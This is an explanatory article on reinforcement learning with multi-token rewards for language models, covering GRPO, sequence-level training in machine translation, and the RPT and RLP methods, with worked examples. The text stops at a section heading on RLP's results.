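# Multi-token reward signals for training language models with reinforcement learning

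## What is a multi-token reward?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers usually train it on real documents, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually follows. With a multi-token reward, the model reads the start of a document, predicts a longer stretch of what follows, most often the next sentence, and receives a score for the whole prediction. In most versions, it writes out some reasoning first. Several research groups have built training methods on such scores since 2025. They hope that a model that has to work out where a passage is heading will learn to reason and plan better than one that only predicts the next token.

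Multi-token rewards combine next-token prediction and reinforcement learning, two kinds of training that developers normally keep separate. They are hard to understand without some knowledge of both.

### Next-token prediction

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. An example in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

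Training starts from the same probabilities. At each position the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the document continues with "all", the loss (in natural logarithms) is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. A model that was certain of the right token would have a loss of zero. Over a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the training loss is the average:

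L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce L, the log-loss or cross-entropy loss. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct token at every position.

During this training, the model never continues from its own guesses, a method called teacher forcing. Suppose the model gives "the" the highest probability where the document has "all". Training records the loss, discards the guess and moves to the next position with the real text, "So long and thanks for all", as context. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) insist on distinguishing teacher forcing from what happens when people use the model, because then each token it produces, including any mistake, becomes part of the context for the next one.

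Next-token prediction does score whole sentences, in a sense. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The log-losses of the tokens therefore add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to exactly that sentence. But this scores only one exact wording, and it scores each token given all the earlier real tokens. A reward for a predicted sentence can also give credit for other wordings, and the model can predict the sentence without seeing any of its real tokens.

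### Reinforcement learning on text

In reinforcement learning, the language model is called the policy. Given a context, it samples a complete output, called a rollout. A procedure then scores the rollout, and this score is the reward. Training adjusts the model to raise the average reward over many contexts and rollouts. These terms come from older work on games and robots, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains how they apply to text.

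The usual tool is the policy gradient. A rollout's probability is again a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and when one differentiates the average reward each token contributes a term of its own:

change in parameters ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(token | text so far)

Here π is the probability the policy gives to the token it sampled, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely. Ψ measures how well things turned out. The update makes the token more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

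The update in this formula uses only tokens that the model sampled, so the model learns nothing from an excellent answer that never appears among the rollouts. The reward enters the formula only as a number, so researchers don't need to differentiate the procedure that produced it. The reward can therefore come from a person, a string comparison, or a second language model answering yes or no, which allows researchers to reward a sentence for its meaning.

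Using the raw reward as Ψ works badly in practice. If every reward is zero or one, no rollout ever gets a push downwards, and the updates are noisy because they rest on a handful of samples. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the model does on average in that situation. Lambert notes that a suitable baseline cuts the noise without changing the update one would expect on average. What remains after the subtraction is the advantage. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a separate value model, typically another network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which takes the baseline from the rollouts themselves. In its simplest form it has four steps:

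1. Sample a group of G rollouts from the same context.
2. Score each one, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each and divide by the group's standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std.
4. Use Aᵢ as the advantage of every token in rollout i.

In a group of eight rollouts where two earn 1 and six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one rollout succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65, so a success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. If none succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes no gradient. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a critical failure of this kind of training. The problem gets worse on harder tasks, such as predicting a whole sentence of someone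 else's prose.

Dividing by the standard deviation is disputed because it gives extra weight to contexts where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for that reason, although Lambert points out that a hard problem with one lucky success may be the one worth learning from. The full algorithm also limits how far one round of updates can usefully shift a token's probability, and penalises drift from a frozen copy of the model. Neither changes step 4, which is the crude part. *FIPO* (2026) objects that GRPO gives every step of a rollout the same credit, whatever the step contributed. If a rollout contains one useful inference and ten lines of irrelevant reasoning, and reaches the right answer, GRPO reinforces the irrelevant lines as much as the inference.

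Much current reinforcement learning for reasoning uses verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name from *Tulu 3* (2024). An automatic check, such as comparing a final number with the known answer to a mathematics problem, gives a fixed reward if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. RLVR therefore needs questions with checkable answers, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, see that dependence on human-made data as its main constraint.

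Ordinary text is one way around the shortage. Any document can be split in two, and the second half is then an answer to the question of what comes after the first. This gives an almost unlimited supply of questions, but what counts as a correct answer is much less clear than in arithmetic.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A reward is multi-token when its target, the real text that the model has to predict and is scored against, is a segment rather than a single token. A segment is several tokens that form a unit. Li and colleagues, for example, use sentences of 16 to 256 tokens. The term "multi-token" could also describe other features of a training method, and papers with similar titles often vary different ones.

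Whether a reward is multi-token depends on the length of the target, not the length of the thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its prediction. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) let a model write a long thought and then reward it for predicting a single token correctly. The rollout may run to thousands of tokens, but nearly all of them belong to the thought.

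Algorithms also differ in the unit of text that receives an update. GRPO computes one advantage for the whole rollout and copies it to each token, while PPO's value model yields a different advantage at every token. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. Group Sequence Policy Optimization limits how far an update can move the probability of a complete output, whereas GRPO sets the limit token by token. A researcher can combine any of these methods with a target of one token or fifty, because they affect only how the reward is distributed and not what earns it.

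Multi-token rewards are most easily confused with "multi-token prediction", the established name for having a network output more than one token in a single step. Models that do this have extra modules that predict tokens further ahead. According to *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 brought the technique to the scale of the largest models, and many frontier models now use it. The modules can also speed up generation by drafting several tokens with little compute for the main model to check in parallel. Multi-token prediction is usually trained by supervised learning on real text, without rollouts or rewards. A model trained with sentence rewards, on the other hand, normally writes its predicted sentence one token at a time.

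### One passage, scored three ways

An example from Li and colleagues shows why the choice of target matters. The passage is the solution to a school puzzle that asks how many legs a hen, six dogs and seven palpigrades (tiny relatives of spiders) have in total. Alex says 46, Ben 52, Cecilia 66, Dora 78 and Edith 82. The solution uses x for the number of legs on one palpigrade, so the total is 2 + 24 + 7x, or 7(x + 3) + 5, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The context stops there. The actual next sentence begins "82 is the only number" and explains that none of the other answers leaves a remainder of 5, so only Edith can be right.

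Log-loss scores that sentence one token at a time. Suppose "82" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.02 at the start of the sentence. The loss at that position is about 3.9. When the model predicts the name, the real text before it already contains 82, and Edith says 82 in the puzzle, so "Edith" might get a probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05. Almost all the arithmetic is needed to predict the first token. But the loss of 3.9 could mean either that the model couldn't do the division or that it had the answer ready and put most of its probability on starting the sentence with "Only".

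With the single-token reward, the model can try all five divisions in a thought before it outputs one token. It gets one point if that token is "82" and nothing otherwise.

With the sentence reward, the model writes a thought and then a full sentence, and a second language model, the judge, decides whether that sentence means the same as the real one. The model that Li and colleagues trained worked through the five remainders in its thought, then predicted that Edith is right because only her answer satisfies the condition. Their rule for the judge requires the same meaning but allows different wording, so that prediction should earn the point.

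The two rewards can differ in either direction, as a few possible predictions show. The second prediction paraphrases the trained model's sentence, and the others are invented.

| Predicted sentence | Point if only the first token counts | Point if the meaning counts |
|---|---|---|
| 82 is the only one of the five numbers that leaves a remainder of 5, so only Edith can be right. | 1 | 1 |
| Only Edith's 82 leaves a remainder of 5, so she is right. | 0 | 1 |
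| 82 is too many legs, so Dora must be right. | 1 | 0 |
| A palpigrade therefore has eight legs. | 0 | 0 |

Log-loss has no column because it isn't computed on sentences the model wrote. The prediction in the last row is true, since seven palpigrades with eight legs each do bring the total to 82, and a model would need more reasoning to reach it than to reach the real sentence. It still gets no reward, because the solution happens to have a different sentence at that point.

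Li and colleagues argue that predicting a segment generally takes deeper reasoning than predicting a token. This puzzle supports that claim less than it seems to, because a model that knew the sentence would open with a number would need the same five divisions to predict that number. Here, rewarding the whole sentence mainly keeps the choice of opening word from determining the score. In other texts, the reasoning may not affect the wording until the tenth or twentieth word, so a longer target could help more.

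The central question is whether rewarding a sentence for its meaning trains reasoning and planning better than scoring single tokens does. A comparison with ordinary next-token prediction cannot settle this alone, because replacing log-loss with a sentence reward also adds the thought, the rollouts and the judge, any of which might explain a gain. A comparison with a single-token reward comes closer, since both methods use a thought and rollouts. The answer also depends on whether anyone can reliably tell a good prediction from a bad one when many phrasings would do, whether training can credit the right tokens of the thought when the whole sentence gets a single point, and whether the model learns to reason or learns something else that is rewarded.

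## Why would scoring several tokens teach anything that scoring each token does not?

One can argue that scoring several tokens together teaches nothing extra, because a segment's log-loss is the sum of its tokens' log-losses. Suppose a recipe says "For the batter you need" and continues "two large eggs", with each word a single token. A model gives "two" a probability of 0.2, "large" 0.1 after "two", and "eggs" 0.9 after "two large". The segment's probability is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018, so its log-loss is −log 0.018, or 4.02. The log-losses of the three tokens are 1.61, 2.30 and 0.11, which also add up to 4.02.

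The training updates are also the same, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Scoring the log-probability of whole segments, while still feeding the model the real text, changes nothing except perhaps how much long segments count relative to short ones. *SEARNN*, a paper on training recurrent networks, likewise points out that the usual loss under teacher forcing is already a sequence-level loss.

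A reward for a longer target therefore has to differ from next-token prediction in more than length. It could differ in three ways: the model may continue from its own output instead of the real text, it may write a thought first, or the score may depend on what the segment means.

### Continuing from its own output

Sampling alone does not remove the equivalence with next-token prediction. Suppose the model samples three tokens and earns 1 for exactly "two large eggs" and 0 for anything else. It succeeds in 18 of every 1,000 rollouts on average, so the expected reward is the segment's probability, p = 0.018. The gradient of p is p · ∇ log p, which is the teacher-forced gradient multiplied by 0.018. On average, this training pushes the model in the same direction as next-token prediction, but much more weakly and with a lot of noise. Only rollouts that match the real text token for token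 earn the reward, so the model gets no credit for recovering from a mistake.

The factor p also means that passages the model finds hard barely affect training. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out this weakness in VeriFree, a method with a probability-based reward, where the model learns nothing if it starts with almost no chance of reaching the reference answer.

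Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, do the calculation in the other direction and show that log-loss is itself a policy gradient. They treat each token as a complete round of reinforcement learning, in which the model samples one token a and receives a reward. With x as the real token, the derivation takes three steps:

1. The gradient of log π(x) is ∇π(x) / π(x).
2. The same quantity is a sum over the whole vocabulary, Σₐ [1(a = x) / π(a)] · ∇π(a), where 1(a = x) is one for the real token and zero for all others.
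3. Since ∇π(a) = π(a) · ∇ log π(a), the sum is an average over sampled tokens of [1(a = x) / π(a)] · ∇ log π(a).

The expression in square brackets is the reward, which is 1/π for the right token and zero for every wrong one. A model that gives "large" a probability of 0.1 would sample it one time in ten and receive a reward of 10 for it, which exactly cancels the weakening factor. The same holds for the segment, where the reward for an exact match is about 56. In practice, sampling is unnecessary because the document supplies the right token every time. Wrong tokens lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to one.

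The model's own output starts to matter when the score gives some credit to text that differs from the reference. Machine translation researchers tried such scores a decade before the current work.

### What happened in machine translation

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) describes two faults in word-by-word training. The first, called exposure bias, is that under teacher forcing a model never has to continue from its own mistakes, so errors accumulate when it generates text. The second is that researchers judged translations by BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a human one, but trained models with a loss that measured something else.

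The MIXER method began with ordinary next-token training, because plain reinforcement learning from a random start never converged in the experiments. It then used reinforcement learning on the last two or three words of each sentence, with BLEU or a similar measure as the reward, and added a few more words at a time until the model was generating whole sentences by itself. On German–English translation, the BLEU score rose from 17.74 to 20.73.

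MIXER changed both the source of the context and the score. Another method in the same comparison changed only the context, which helps separate the two effects. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* proposed feeding the model some of its own words during training while keeping the per-token loss. This can train the model to produce the wrong word. If the real sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the loss still treats "walk" as the correct fifth word. Yet the approach reached 20.12 in translation, about four-fifths of MIXER's gain, without a sentence-level score. On writing headlines for news stories, it did slightly worse than ordinary training (12.18 against 13.01 on ROUGE-2, another overlap measure), while MIXER reached 16.22.

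So the sentence-level score seems to have mattered much more for headlines than for translation. Some of the headline gain also came from fitting ROUGE in particular, because the model that MIXER trained on ROUGE scored only 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of ordinary training.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, doubted that the reward caused the improvement. When they trained a translation system with a BLEU reward, its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72. Their explanation is that a model mostly samples tokens it already considers likely, and a positive reward makes sampled tokens more likely, regardless of quality. The probabilities become more peaked, which can improve BLEU by itself.

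They also simulated how far a reward can raise the right token in the model's ranking. If that token started as the model's second choice, training made it the first choice within 100,000 steps. If it started third or fourth, it did not become the first choice, and if it started lower, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps. In the real system, when the first choice was wrong, the right token was fourth or lower about half the time.

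GRPO avoids the constant-reward effect, since equal rewards cancel out, but it is still limited to what the model samples.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found the reward more useful. A constant reward added only 0.09 points on average. Real rewards matter when the model has something left to learn. They added only about half a point on the kind of text the system had already been trained on. When the system was adapted to a new kind of text, subtitles of TED talks, they added up to 4.5 points with a policy gradient and up to 6.7 with a method that compares five sampled translations of each sentence.

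In the same experiment, though, ordinary fine-tuning on the reference translations gained 9.0 points, more than training with any of the rewards. Kiegeland and Kreutzer think reinforcement learning is promising where there are rewards but no references. A model that predicts documents always has a reference, so exposing it to its own errors seems, by itself, a weak reason to replace next-token prediction.

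### Writing a thought first

A thought changes the mathematics more. Let z be the thought and a the real continuation, and let the reward be the log-probability of a given the context and z. The gradient then has two terms, as *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* explains:

gradient = average over sampled thoughts of [ log p(a | context, z) · ∇ log π(z | context) + ∇ log p(a | context, z) ]

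The second term is ordinary next-token training on the real continuation, with the thought added to the context. The first term changes the probability of each thought according to how well it predicts the text, which has no counterpart in next-token training. Documents rarely contain the reasoning that would predict their next line, so there are usually no real tokens to copy, and the model has to find useful thoughts by sampling.

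But all this also happens with a one-token target. In *RLP* (2025), the model writes a thought before predicting a single token, and its reward is the increase in that token's log-probability over a prediction made without the thought. So the thought is a reason to use reinforcement learning, but not yet a reason to use longer targets.

A longer target changes which thoughts receive a high reward. Suppose a thought about the recipe raises the probability of "two" from 0.2 to 0.3, of "large" from 0.1 to 0.4 and of "eggs" from 0.9 to 0.95. If the reward is the gain in log-probability, scoring only the first token gives log(0.3/0.2), or 0.41. Scoring the whole segment gives 0.41 + 1.39 + 0.05 = 1.85, and three-quarters of that comes from "large", which the single-token reward doesn't include. By the chain rule, the segment reward is still a sum over tokens, but the model has to use one thought,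 written before the segment begins, to predict all of them. The segment reward therefore trains the model to consider the size of the eggs before it sees the real "two", which it could put off if it wrote a new thought before each token.

### Scoring the meaning

A score for meaning can't be written as a sum of separate scores for each token. If the real text is "two large eggs", a judge model should accept "a couple of big eggs" and reject "two large onions", although the first shares one word with the real text and the second shares two. Whether "couple" deserves credit depends on the words after it, so giving each token a fixed number of points can't reproduce the judge's decisions.

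It does not follow that the score contains knowledge the text lacked. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all its phrasings, and a model that predicted every next token perfectly would get that sum right too. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the general version of this objection about fine-tuning with learned rewards. Turning data into a reward can only lose information, and sampling from the model cannot create any. A judge that reduces a sentence to yes or no certainly loses some, even if its own training supplies knowledge of what counts as a paraphrase. (A reward for matching also favours committing to the likeliest continuation, which log-loss does not.)

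Swamy and colleagues compared several explanations for why reinforcement learning often does better anyway, and found most support for a gap between generation and verification. In some tasks, a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. A simple checker is then easy to learn, and reinforcement learning only has to search among models that score well on it. This could carry over to predicted sentences, since comparing two sentences is probably easier than writing the right one. But their explanation concerns rewards learned from data such as human preferences, and the gap may not be the same size for predicting the next line of a document.

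### A task where next-token prediction gets stuck

The appeal to a perfect next-token predictor also assumes enough data to train one. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task where that assumption fails. The input is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their parity, defined here as their product. The training data mixes short sequences, which give the bits and then the answer, with long ones, which give the bits and then the running product after each bit, so every step takes one multiplication. After the bits −1, +1, −1, a short sequence continues with +1 and a long one with −1, −1, +1.

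Models learn the long form quickly. The short form is extremely hard for neural networks because knowing even d − 1 of the bits doesn't help predict the answer, and researchers believe the number of examples needed to learn it grows exponentially with d. If a share p of the training sequences are long, then after next-token training the model writes a correct long answer with probability p and otherwise guesses. At p = 0.25, its sampled answers are right 62.5% of the time.

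Greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely token, does worse. The most likely first token is a copy of the first bit, since every long answer and half the short ones start that way. The probability of stopping after that token is 0.6 and the probability of continuing is 0.4, so the model stops, and the first bit is the right answer only half the time. Continuing becomes more likely than stopping only when p exceeds one third.

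Now the model samples answers, and a simple reinforcement learning algorithm trains it on the correct ones. The algorithm keeps all the long answers but only half the short ones, so the odds of a long answer double with each round. One round raises p from 0.25 to 0.4, which is above one third, so greedy decoding switches to the long form and gets every answer right. Starting from p = 0.01, the switch would take six rounds. Rewarding correctness changes the proportions of long and short answers, which log-loss had trained the model to copy from the data however often the short ones were wrong.

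The theorem covers a simplified model, a series of linear predictors whose inputs include products of the latest token with each bit. It assumes that the reward checks every step of a long answer, that the training data already contains correct long sequences, and that their share does not shrink exponentially as d grows. Under these conditions, a model trained on next-token prediction and then with reinforcement learning learns parity in a number of steps polynomial in d.

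Transformers behaved much the same way in experiments. With 50 bits and p = 0.25, their accuracy under greedy decoding was still at chance after next-token training on about ten million sequences. GRPO then raised it to 100% with a tiny fraction as many sequences, provided it did not start too early, and the models' answers grew from one token to fifty. Rewarding only the final answer was enough. With 11 or 12 bits, next-token training eventually succeeded without GRPO, so the obstacle was the number of examples, not the size of the network.

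The jump from 50% to 100% makes the effect look larger than it is. Before any reinforcement learning, the model already wrote long answers a quarter of the time, and these were all correct, so discarding its short answers would have given perfect accuracy. Reinforcement learning made this rare but reliable method the default. It had nothing to amplify when the model had not learned the method. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained small models to multiply seven-digit numbers, with worked solutions in a tenth of the examples, none of the three runs learned from those solutions, and reinforcement learning also failed.

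Tsilivis and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, training the 3-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 on school mathematics problems. Only 5% of the fine-tuning examples showed their reasoning. With fine-tuning alone, accuracy levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned on examples that all included reasoning. GRPO quickly closed the gap and then raised accuracy further, with solutions that no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers attribute this to the model's original training data.

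These theories support rewarding a result and letting the model work out how to reach it, but they don't show that the target should be long. In parity, the answer is one token and only the reasoning is long. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also rewards only the final token, in a task where the model must follow a chain of links to its end, and finds that this produces reasoning only with the right training data. The theories apply to predicted sentences by analogy. Text that spells out its reasoning is uncommon, and a reward for good predictions might make a model write out reasoning far more often than it appears in the training documents.

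### Sharper or more varied starting models

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model already samples, the starting model matters a lot. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) links success in later training to coverage, which is roughly whether the model gives good answers enough probability for sampling to find them. It also proves that next-token prediction improves coverage, even though coverage is not its training objective. One might then expect a model with more varied output to be a better starting point.

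Wu and colleagues tested this by changing the reward implicit in log-loss. A larger reward for the right token sharpens the model's probabilities, and a smaller one flattens them. In another version, they penalised every wrong token outside the model's top 100 choices. They trained models from scratch on 600 billion tokens, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO on mathematics. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks with 128 attempts at each problem.

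| Parameters | Standard log-loss | Sharper | Flatter | Unlikely tokens penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 20.49 | 21.34 | 21.37 | 21.25 |
| 10 billion | 14.37 | 16.18 | 14.49 | 16.50 |
| 20 billion | 34.79 | 36.06 | 32.41 | 36.02 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that precision prepares a model for reinforcement learning better than diversity does. Results from the two larger models support this, though most gains over standard log-loss are below two points, and the sharper and flatter versions tie at 4 billion parameters. The flatter models also lost their variety early in reinforcement learning, and their answers became much shorter. However, the flatter 20-billion-parameter model was slightly more likely than the sharper one to succeed at least once in 64 attempts (68.03% versus 67.54%).

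This result may be compatible with that of Choshen and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. They blamed peaked probabilities for keeping better tokens from being sampled. But in the translation simulations, a reward could make the right token the most likely one only if it already ranked near the top. A flatter model spreads probability over thousands of unlikely tokens, which does little to raise the right token's rank.

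## What happens when a model is rewarded for a single token it has reasoned about?

Two single-token methods from 2025, Microsoft's Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) and NVIDIA's RLP, are the fairest comparisons for a sentence reward. RPT's reward is all or nothing, while RLP's is graded.

### One point for the right token

In RPT, Dong and colleagues show the model a document's text up to a given position and ask it to reason step by step about the most probable next token, then write its answer in a box. They also tell it that the token may begin with a space. The model produces eight rollouts for each position, and GRPO compares them.

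Checking the answer takes some care. The prediction in the box is a string of characters, and the model may have divided it into tokens differently from the document. RPT therefore compares bytes, the units in which computers store text. Let y be the prediction, l its length in bytes, and x the reference continuation, which is the text that really follows. The reward is:

r = 1 if y equals the first l bytes of x and a token of x ends at byte l; otherwise r = 0

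In one of the paper's examples, a text on Coulomb's law begins "Electric force grows with charge" and continues " size and decreases". If the tokens are " size", " and" and " decreases", they end 5, 9 and 19 bytes into the continuation.

| Prediction | Bytes | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| " size" | 5 | 1 | Matches, and ends where a token ends |
| " size and" | 9 | 1 | Matches across two tokens |
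| " siz" | 4 | 0 | Matches, but stops inside a token |
| "size" | 4 | 0 | Lacks the space |
| " magnitude" | 10 | 0 | Similar meaning, different bytes |

This is a prefix reward, which counts a prediction of any length as correct if it matches the beginning of the reference continuation. The rule allows longer predictions, as the second row shows, but gives the model no incentive to make them, because " size and" earns the same point as " size" and includes another token that could be wrong.

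Dong and colleagues first filtered the positions by entropy, because generating eight long thoughts about an obvious token would waste compute. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, and equals −Σ p log p over the possible tokens. It is zero when the model is certain. If only four words could follow "So long and thanks for", with probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, the entropy would be about 1.21. The researchers ran a small model with 1.5 billion parameters over the documents, calculated the entropy of its 16 most likely tokens at each position, and dropped the positions where it was low.

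High entropy doesn't guarantee that reasoning will help. After "grows with charge", a model may assign similar probabilities to "size" and "magnitude", and reasoning can't determine which word the writer preferred. In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) checked the filter by training a 30-billion-parameter model with RPT and testing it on 2,048 tokens from the fifth of positions with the highest entropy. Without reasoning, the model predicted about 48% of them correctly throughout training. With reasoning, its accuracy rose from 29% to 55%. They conclude that the filter keeps many tokens that need no reasoning. Reasoning could still have helped with the half that the model got wrong without it, but by the end of training it added only about seven points.

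### What the model learned from RPT

Dong and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, for 1,000 steps on OmniMATH, a collection of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. With 256 positions per step and eight rollouts per position, training used about two million rollouts. They then measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly in 200 held-out problems. "Hard" positions are those with entropy above 1.5. Even "easy" positions have entropy above 0.5, which excludes the most predictable tokens.

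| Next-token accuracy (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no thought | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Original model, with a thought | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After RPT, with a thought | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

The middle row is surprising because thinking usually improves a reasoning model's answers, but here it made them much less accurate. In *LoopRPT*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, from 19.19% to 7.44% on hard tokens. Nobody had trained these models to reason about the next token of a document, which is very different from solving the problem that the document discusses. Dong and colleagues tried seven wordings of the prompt on the original model. With the worst wording, at least one of eight attempts was right at 8.5% of positions, and with the best, at 19%. So at the start of training, at least four in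 five groups of eight attempts would contain no correct answer, and GRPO would learn nothing from them.

Most of the rise from 1.41% to 23.75% therefore probably comes from the model learning to do the task at all. The original model predicting directly is a more useful baseline. The trained model beats it by 3.3 points on hard tokens, but may generate hundreds of tokens of reasoning before each prediction. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the material, because the original model had not trained on the OmniMATH solutions. Accuracy kept rising with more training, and Dong and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to it, but the curve has three free parameters and was fitted to only six checkpoints.

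What the model can do afterwards matters more than how well it predicts tokens. Dong and colleagues trained several models with RLVR on 256 mathematics questions with checkable answers, then tested them on another 200. RLVR raised the original model's score from 51.2% to 52.7% and the RPT model's from 56.3% to 58.3%. A third model, which had continued ordinary next-token training on the same OmniMATH text, had fallen to 10.7% before RLVR and rose only to 13.0%. Almost all of RPT's lead was there before RLVR began, so RPT seems to have made the model better at mathematics without making it learn much faster from further training. The lead is also not much larger than the noise, since a score on 200 questions has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points.

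RPT also helped a little on general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, the RPT model scored 71.1% and the original scored 68.9% when both could reason. Dong and colleagues draw attention to the RPT model's lead over a 32-billion-parameter model, but that model had to answer without reasoning. They put the lead at about 22 points, though it is nearly 15.

"Reinforcement Pre-Training" (RPT) acknowledges three limits. Its experiments mainly tested one size of model and trained mostly on mathematical text. They also started from a model that could already reason, so they leave open whether RPT can teach reasoning to a model that has only had ordinary training.

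### A reward for useful thoughts

Suppose a thought raises the probability of the right token from 2% to 10%. Under RPT, the model gets no credit for that thought unless it then happens to sample the token, which it will fail to do nine times in ten. *RLP* removes this element of luck. After the model writes a thought c, the training program reads off the probability that the model now gives to the real next token x. It compares this with the probability from a second copy of the model, which sees the context but no thought:

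r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context)

The difference is the information-gain reward, which is positive if the thought helped and negative if it misled. The second copy, p̄, is a running average of the model. After each step, its parameters become 0.999 times their old values plus 0.001 times the model's current ones. The researchers wanted the copy to lag because the gap between it and the model would shrink towards zero if it kept pace. They didn't freeze it because a frozen copy would become an outdated standard. After 200 steps, the length of several of their runs, the starting model still makes up 82% of the average.

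NVIDIA's project page for *RLP* illustrates the method with a thought in which the model recalls where a process gets its energy and so predicts the token "sunlight". In a similar example with invented numbers, the context is "Plants make their own food using", and the only plausible next tokens are "sunlight" and "water". The document's next token is "sunlight", and the second copy gives it a probability of 0.2. The model writes four thoughts (G = 4). RLP computes each thought's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the thought's reward and multiplying the result by G/(G − 1), here 4/3, to correct for that reward being included in the mean. It does not divide by the standard deviation.

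| Probability of "sunlight" after the thought | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | −0.69 | −1.19 |

The update makes the first two thoughts more likely and the other two less likely. It applies only to the thoughts' tokens and leaves out the next-token term that normally comes with a log-probability reward, so the model can improve only by producing better thoughts.

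By these formulas, the second copy's baseline has no effect on the update. All four thoughts share the same baseline, so subtracting the mean cancels it. If the copy had given "sunlight" a probability of 0.5, the rewards would have been 0.18, −0.51, −0.92 and −1.61, but the advantages would still have been those in the table. The researchers can use the baseline to see whether thinking helps. They tried four speeds for the running average, and the overall scores ranged only from 38.82 to 39.54, which could easily be noise.

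With the 0.5 baseline, the second thought has a negative reward but a positive advantage, so training reinforces a thought that made the prediction worse. *RLP* defends this by arguing that the update moves probability from worse thoughts to less bad ones, which raises the average reward, and that later thoughts may become useful.

### Why the average reward is a fall in cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is the average log-loss a model would have on tokens drawn with their real frequencies. The link to the reward takes three steps:

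1. Fix the context and the thought, and let p*(x) be how often real documents continue this context with x.
2. The average reward is then Σ p*(x) log p(x | context, c) − Σ p*(x) log p̄(x | context).
3. Each sum is minus a cross-entropy, so the average reward is the cross-entropy without the thought minus the cross-entropy with it.

The argument depends on the model writing its thought before it sees x, since otherwise the thought could simply contain the answer.

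Suppose real documents continue the sentence about plants with "sunlight" 60% of the time and "water" 40%. The second copy assigns these words probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a cross-entropy of 1.05. A thought that changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the cross-entropy to 0.67. The reward for that thought is 1.10 when the document has "sunlight" and −0.69 when it has "water". The average reward is 0.38, which equals the drop in cross-entropy.

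An overconfident thought that gives "sunlight" a probability of 0.99 receives an RLP reward of 1.60 when that is the next word in the document and −4.38 when it isn't, for an average of −0.79. RPT ranks this thought above the well-calibrated one because, if the model samples its answer, the overconfident thought leads to the right token 59.8% of the time and the well-calibrated one only 52%. RLP's reward is therefore highest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows in the documents, while RPT's favours putting as much probability as possible on the most common word.

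### What the model learned from RLP

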